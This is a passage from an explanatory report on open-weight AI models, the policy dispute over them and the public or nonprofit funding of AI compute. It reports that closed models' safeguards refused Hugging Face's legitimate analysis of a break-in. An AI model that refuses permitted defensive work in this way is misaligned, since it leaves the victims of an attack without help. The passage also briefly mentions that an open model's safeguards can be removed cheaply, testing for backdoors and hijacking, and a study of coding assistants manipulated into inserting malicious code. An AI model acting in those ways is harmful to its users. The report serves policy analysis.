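The investment figures don't support Ball's prediction so far. Four months after his posts, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to compute and infrastructure. Price cuts and discounts had reduced its third-quarter sales by only about 3 percent. These figures can't disprove his long-run prediction, because companies make such commitments years ahead.

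Other companies also lower prices. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes eight days in July when Meta and SpaceX, as well as Moonshot, released cheaper competitors to the leading models. A ban on open weights would leave much of that competition in place.

Z.ai is further evidence against the claim that only governments would pay. It had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock market value of $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. Private investors clearly expect a developer of open models to make money eventually. But the House chairmen say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, so Z.ai doesn't show that the business would survive on private money alone.

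Ball treats slower progress as a drawback. Someone who fears losing control of advanced AI could accept his whole argument and count it in favour of open models. They would still have to weigh slower progress at the frontier against the wider spread of whatever frontier developers had already built.

### The case for openness

The clearest example of open models helping defenders comes from OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the break-in with AI, which meant giving a model the attacker's real commands and code. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the closed models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell the victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending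 sensitive data outside the company.

GLM-5.2 was useful here because it doesn't refuse such work, which is also what worries critics. Closed labs could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and small companies are less likely to be given access.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model directly. AISI says that some of its safety research requires them. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks that retrain the model for thousands of steps at a time, which would be impossible through a chat window. Outsiders can examine an open model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and they don't lose access if they publish findings the developer dislikes.

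Open models also cost less to use. Ball pointed out that Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, so a low price per token may not mean a low total cost. AISI's figures account for this by comparing the cost of completing the same hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The estimates use the developers' advertised prices. Lower prices benefit users but also make attacks cheaper.

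The broadest argument concerns power. If three or four companies control all capable AI, they can raise prices, withdraw a model or refuse a customer, and a failure at one affects everyone who depends on it. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Openness has so far moved some of this power to a few Chinese companies. Of the ten models that processed the most text on the routing service OpenRouter in August, eight had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. But anyone can host those models, so their makers have less power over users than a closed supplier does.

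### The dispute in Washington

Kimi K3 turned these arguments into a political dispute. In the week after Moonshot announced the model, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly training on American models' answers on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Uren reports that Ball and Lambert, who disagree about much else, both doubted that such copying explained the model's performance. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the government was complaining about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, which it could punish without restricting open weights.

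On 24 July, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter opposing a crackdown on open models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are difficult to trace or reverse. Its signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to fund compute and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

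Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the list of signatories. By August the list was many times longer and included OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. Signing or not signing is weak evidence of principle, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

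According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open models but decided against it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill in Congress that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairmen's report in November took a similar position.

A writer for Just Security proposes instead that the government help set common tests for every model, open or closed, American or foreign. The tests would cover hidden backdoors, hijacking and resistance to tricks that defeat safeguards. They would address the fear of foreign models more precisely than a ban by country. For open models, though, the tests would also have to measure what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. Otherwise a model could pass, and someone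 could then make it dangerous for about $1,200.

### Should people fear nonprofits' models?

Most of the evidence above concerns the companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Ai2, has the same formal weaknesses as their models, but it is more than a year behind the frontier, and a criminal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. Releasing Olmo 3 therefore adds almost no risk.

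A fully open release includes training code and data as well as weights. Someone could use Ai2's code and data to learn how to train a model, though they would still need the chips. But outsiders can also check what went into the model. If Ai2 filtered dangerous biology from its training data, a sceptic could search the data for any that remained, while Z.ai's users would have to trust the company.

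A nonprofit that reached the frontier would face the same choice as Z.ai, probably with less money for safety tests. Instead of publishing the weights, it could run the model on its own servers, monitor its use and give the weights only to researchers it has vetted. It would then have to pay for the inference that open developers leave to their users.

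## What has been tried to close the gap, and how far does it reach?

Governments, charities and technology companies have tried to give outside researchers more compute and money. None of these efforts could pay for a frontier model, but some are large enough to keep independent research going. OMAI, which builds open models for science, has about $30 million a year, nearly twice the compute cost of the whole Olmo 3 family. The largest plan, in Europe, has not yet supplied any chips.

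### Free compute for American researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, lends researchers computers that they could not afford to rent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. Much of the help comes from companies, which have contributed about $100 million in kind, according to *Pushing the boundaries of AI development* (Dempsey, 2026). At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million and Microsoft $20 million (Fierce Sensors, *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*).

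Applying is fairly easy. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) explains that researchers submit a proposal of less than three pages, which at least two reviewers read. A committee then matches successful proposals to computers, and applicants hear within three months. Every organisation that supplies resources has a seat on this committee, and the pilot's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher who plans to look for flaws in one of these companies' models may not want that company to see the proposal. Applicants can hide it from the companies only if they request government-funded resources alone.

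NVIDIA gives each team it supports at least four DGX servers, with eight chips each, for at least a month. Those 32 chips are eight times as many as a typical academic could use in 2024, and they provide about 23,000 chip-hours in a month. The final training of the larger Olmo 3 base model took 1.1 million chip-hours, about 48 times this minimum allocation.

This is plenty of compute for building small specialised models and testing existing ones. A team at the University of Michigan used 40 Nvidia chips through NAIRR, plus 200,000 chip-hours on a government supercomputer, to build models that predict the properties of molecules. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found a new kind of security risk. NSF and Nvidia picked these examples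 to promote the programme, so they are better evidence of what the compute makes possible than of what most teams achieved.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. The operations centre will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers. The award cannot pay for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals.

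The task force that designed NAIRR asked Congress for $2.6 billion over an initial six years, or about $433 million a year, according to FedScoop's *National AI Task Force seeks $2.6B from Congress for research and development*. It wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for operations alone, whereas the new centre will get $7 million. The size of the request may be one reason Congress has not agreed to it. By comparison, NSF sought $655 million for all its AI work in the 2026 financial year, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Yet $2.6 billion would buy only 27 days of OpenAI's research compute at 2026 rates.

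NAIRR also has no permanent legal basis. MeriTalk reports that in April 2026 four senators reintroduced a bill to give it one, and that the bill will expire unless Congress passes it by the end of December. The House version would fund NAIRR through donations from federal agencies and companies. Such donations can be large. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had offered one million hours on H100 chips. That is nearly enough for the final Olmo 3 run, though OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied the same number of hours in about 35 minutes. But a company can stop donating, and it has the most reason to stop when researchers find something it dislikes.

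### State clusters

Some American states are building their own clusters. New York has a $400 million project called Empire AI for a group of its universities, according to CalMatters (2025). Utah's is smaller. The state, the University of Utah, a family foundation, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE formed a five-year, $50 million partnership around a machine with 264 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Atkins and colleagues.

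If those chips ran day and night on one project, and each did only as much work as an H100, they would need about 174 days to repeat the final training of the larger Olmo 3 base model and 3.6 years to repeat all the work behind the Olmo 3 family. The machine will serve researchers, teachers and businesses across the state, so nobody will get all of it for that long.

A public cluster is not always cheap, either. Over five years, 264 chips can supply at most 11.6 million chip-hours, while $50 million would rent 25 million at $2 an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to Utah, since the partnership may also cover storage, staff and training, and rental prices have risen. The cluster also gives researchers in Utah five years of access at a price that cannot rise halfway through a project.

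California has planned a public computing cluster but has not built it. A 2025 law, the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, sets up a consortium to design the cluster, called CalCompute, and report by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. These provisions take effect only if the state funds them. In August 2026, the official listing for the report, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed nothing filed.

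### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants to build up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. On 30 July 2026 it invited companies and public bodies to bid. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) says the plan combines up to €10 billion of public money with an expected €20 billion from private investors. The EU would pay up to €500 million towards each of four smaller sites and €1 billion towards each of three larger ones, and national governments would match the EU's contribution.

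Most of that money has not been committed yet. In the first phase, the EU itself will contribute at most €1 billion across all seven sites, which fits the figure of about €1 billion that *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports as committed. Most of the public funding will come from the next EU budget, which starts in 2028, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

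Investors have been slow to commit too. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, according to the European Commission. But Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that nobody had submitted a formal bid and the deadline had moved from 12 November to 3 December. Bidders for contracts this large often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids in October is only a mild warning. Still, each site needs €4 billion to €5 billion, according to a Commission estimate cited in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), and raising that much is harder than expressing interest.

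If the plan succeeds, it will be far bigger than anything else governments have tried. Agence Europe reports that each larger site must eventually have at least 100,000 advanced processors, four times the capacity of Europe's leading public AI computer. The smaller sites must reach three times its capacity, or about 75,000 processors. Together, the seven sites would have at least 600,000. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, but newer processors are several times as powerful as an H100, so Europe could match OpenAI's 2025 capacity, though years later. The EU expects to choose the sites in early 2027 and open them within 18 months, and they will reach full size only in a second phase.

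Nonprofits may get little of this. Companies will run the sites on what the tender calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", and public bodies will buy computing time from them. France, for example, has promised to order €100 million of capacity for its public administrations, including research. How much an independent lab gets will depend on how governments share out the time they buy. The plan also leaves Europe dependent on American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them.

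### Models that the public helps to pay for

OMAI pays one team to train models and publish everything. Ai2 (2025) announced an award of $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia, with four universities as partners. The project's cluster, built with Nvidia's B300 systems, began operating in May 2026.

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists several early results. The 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2, which handles video, beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks. Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a different internal design, needed about half the training data to match earlier models in some cases. Both results matter most to people with few chips, because smaller models and shorter training runs cost less.

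Ai2 also argues that a chip-hour is worth more in an open project because other people can reuse the experiments. Development used about 82 percent of the compute for Olmo 3, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 a chip-hour. If ten other groups each avoided a tenth of those experiments, together they would save as much as Ai2 spent on development. The argument is sound, but nobody has measured the savings, and a group saves only on experiments it would otherwise have run. Frontier labs can read the results too, so openness helps small labs more than it narrows their gap with large ones.

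The grant did not keep the team together. Hanna Hajishirzi, who was to lead the University of Washington's part of OMAI, was among the researchers who left Ai2 for Microsoft two months before the cluster opened.

Apertus is an example of what can be trained on a national supercomputer, in this case Switzerland's Alps. The first version, released in September 2025, came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers estimated that training the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost almost $18 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff and experiments. On multilingual tests, they reported results close to those of the best fully open models and at least as good as those of some open-weight models.

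Training a model of this type takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the larger Apertus needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, so public supercomputers can already supply enough compute for the final training run of a strong model. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5, while Apertus scored far lower. Moonshot got more from about the same amount of arithmetic partly through its mixture-of-experts design and much heavier post-training. The Swiss team lacked Moonshot's experience and its budget for experiments, and it had a different goal, which was to build a legally careful, multilingual model that public bodies can inspect.

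### Pooled money

Current AI is a nonprofit that wants to build a free, public alternative to commercial AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that the nonprofit has more than $400 million in commitments, including €100 million from the French government. Other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, describes the backers as funders rather than investors, and none of them expects a financial return.

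Current AI launched in early 2025 and had only just started spending in July 2026, so it has few results to judge. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Even that would buy only 26 days of OpenAI's research compute, but its users may need other things more than a frontier model. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who wants to identify a dying plant and speaks a language that today's models handle badly. Recordings, translations and a modest model could help her a great deal.

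In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, argues that companies should share the cost of open models that all of them can use. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, rely on Chinese models whose developers could change the licence or stop publishing. A share in a consortium would cost either company much less than training its own model.

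If twenty companies each paid $50 million a year, the total of $1 billion would cover about ten days of OpenAI's research compute, so the consortium would not lead the field. But Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and $1 billion a year is nearly three times that rate. A well-run consortium might therefore keep an open model within a year of the frontier, although Z.ai's costs have probably grown since.

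A consortium is hard to fund because any company could wait for the others to pay and then download the model. Software companies have partly overcome this problem with Linux, the free operating system, because each contributes the improvements it needs for its own products. A training run is harder to divide up because it needs most of the money before anyone has a useful model, and members would have to agree in advance on what the model should be good at. A consortium could reward members with early access or a say in the training data, but each privilege would make the project a little less open.

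### Sponsorship by chip and cloud companies

Nvidia avoids the free-rider problem because it gains when other people train and run models. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron coalition, in which it develops open models with other AI companies. It planned to build the first base model on its own cloud with one of the members, France's Mistral. The founding members were companies, so nonprofits benefit mainly by downloading what the coalition publishes, much as Ai2 once built on Meta's Llama.

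Nvidia now has a part in several of these remedies: half of OMAI's budget, the largest pledge to NAIRR at its launch, a share of Utah's cluster and its own coalition. Its interests mostly match those of open researchers, since both want many people to train models. Their interests could diverge over research that made rival chips easier to use. Dempsey notes that most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and thinks NAIRR's mix of machines helps keep other suppliers available as options. Nvidia could also lose interest. If it had withdrawn from OMAI at the start, the project's budget would have fallen from $152 million to $75 million.

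Google's November grant to Ai2 creates a narrower dependence, because it funds work on Google's own weather model, NeuralGCM. Bishop reports that Ai2 will try to make the model reliable in a warmer world, which would help climate scientists. But Google chose the model, and part of the grant is cloud credits that Ai2 can use only on Google's computers. A nonprofit that depended on such grants would have plenty of useful work to do but little control over what it worked on.

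### Training across many sites

Universities together own many chips, so another idea is to link the chips over the internet and train one large model. Slow connections make this hard. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through different examples and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average their changes before the next step to keep the copies identical.

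Training a model with 72 billion parameters produces 72 billion changes at each step, or 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each chip in Utah's cluster can communicate at 400 gigabits a second, so it could send this data in about three seconds. Over an office connection of one gigabit a second, it would take 19 minutes. At that speed, if the calculations for each step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle 99 percent of the time.

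Researchers get around this by letting each site train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of its changes. With 100 steps between exchanges and data compressed a hundredfold, a site would work for 1,000 seconds and communicate for about 12. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same text. If strangers can join, the organisers must also check for faulty or malicious updates. Each site still needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out ordinary home computers.

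Covenant-72B was the largest completed run of this kind as of March 2026. Participants connected their own machines over the internet and trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and less than 1 percent of the estimate for GPT-5. The run shows that the method works at a useful size, but much larger runs would need many more chips, even with better communication between machines.

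In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, Russell Wald of Stanford says that even the best-equipped universities usually have only a few hundred advanced chips. If fifty universities each lent 300, the combined pool would have 15,000, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But if those chips worked together with no loss of efficiency, they could repeat all the computation behind Olmo 3 in just over three weeks.

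### Enough for what?

The table shows the main remedies as annual amounts. The last column shows how long OpenAI would take to spend the same amount on research compute, at the estimated $4 million an hour.

| Remedy | Value per year | Main purpose | OpenAI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $7 million | Support and coordination | Under 2 hours |
| Companies' contributions to NAIRR | About $50 million | Short academic projects | Half a day |
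| Utah's cluster | $10 million | Research, teaching and business in one state | 2.5 hours |
| OMAI | $30 million | Fully open models for science | Under 8 hours |
| Current AI | $80 million, if spread over five years | Public AI tools | 20 hours |
| Google's grant to Ai2 | $6.8 million in total | One climate model | Under 2 hours |
| European gigafactories | About €1.25 billion, if spread over eight years | Compute for companies and public bodies | About two weeks |

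Without the gigafactories, these add up to less than $200 million a year, or about what OpenAI spends on research compute in two days. Even tripling every grant would leave public and nonprofit projects far from the frontier. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) argues that the US government cannot compete with private industry and that, rather than try, it should support the people and problems that large companies neglect.

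For that purpose, the available funding looks much more adequate. A lab that trained one family of models the size of Olmo 3 each year would need about $17 million for compute. Fifty researchers at $350,000 each, the pay of a junior scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, would cost another $17.5 million. The total, about $35 million, is only slightly more than OMAI's annual budget, and Current AI's existing commitments could support two such labs for five years. Smaller projects need even less. EleutherAI trained its own models to study how to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of them. Stella Biderman told Marketplace that EleutherAI runs on grants and donated cloud services.

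Independent labs may find it harder to sustain funding than to raise it once. Taufer and colleagues warn that a one-time purchase of chips can leave researchers with a resource that is "plentiful but obsolete". OMAI's funding lasts five years, and its chips will look old before the funding ends. The NAIRR task force asked for $750 million every two years to keep the equipment up to date, but the operations centre has no budget for hardware.

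More compute would also not give researchers access to the companies' unreleased models, which some of the most important safety research needs.
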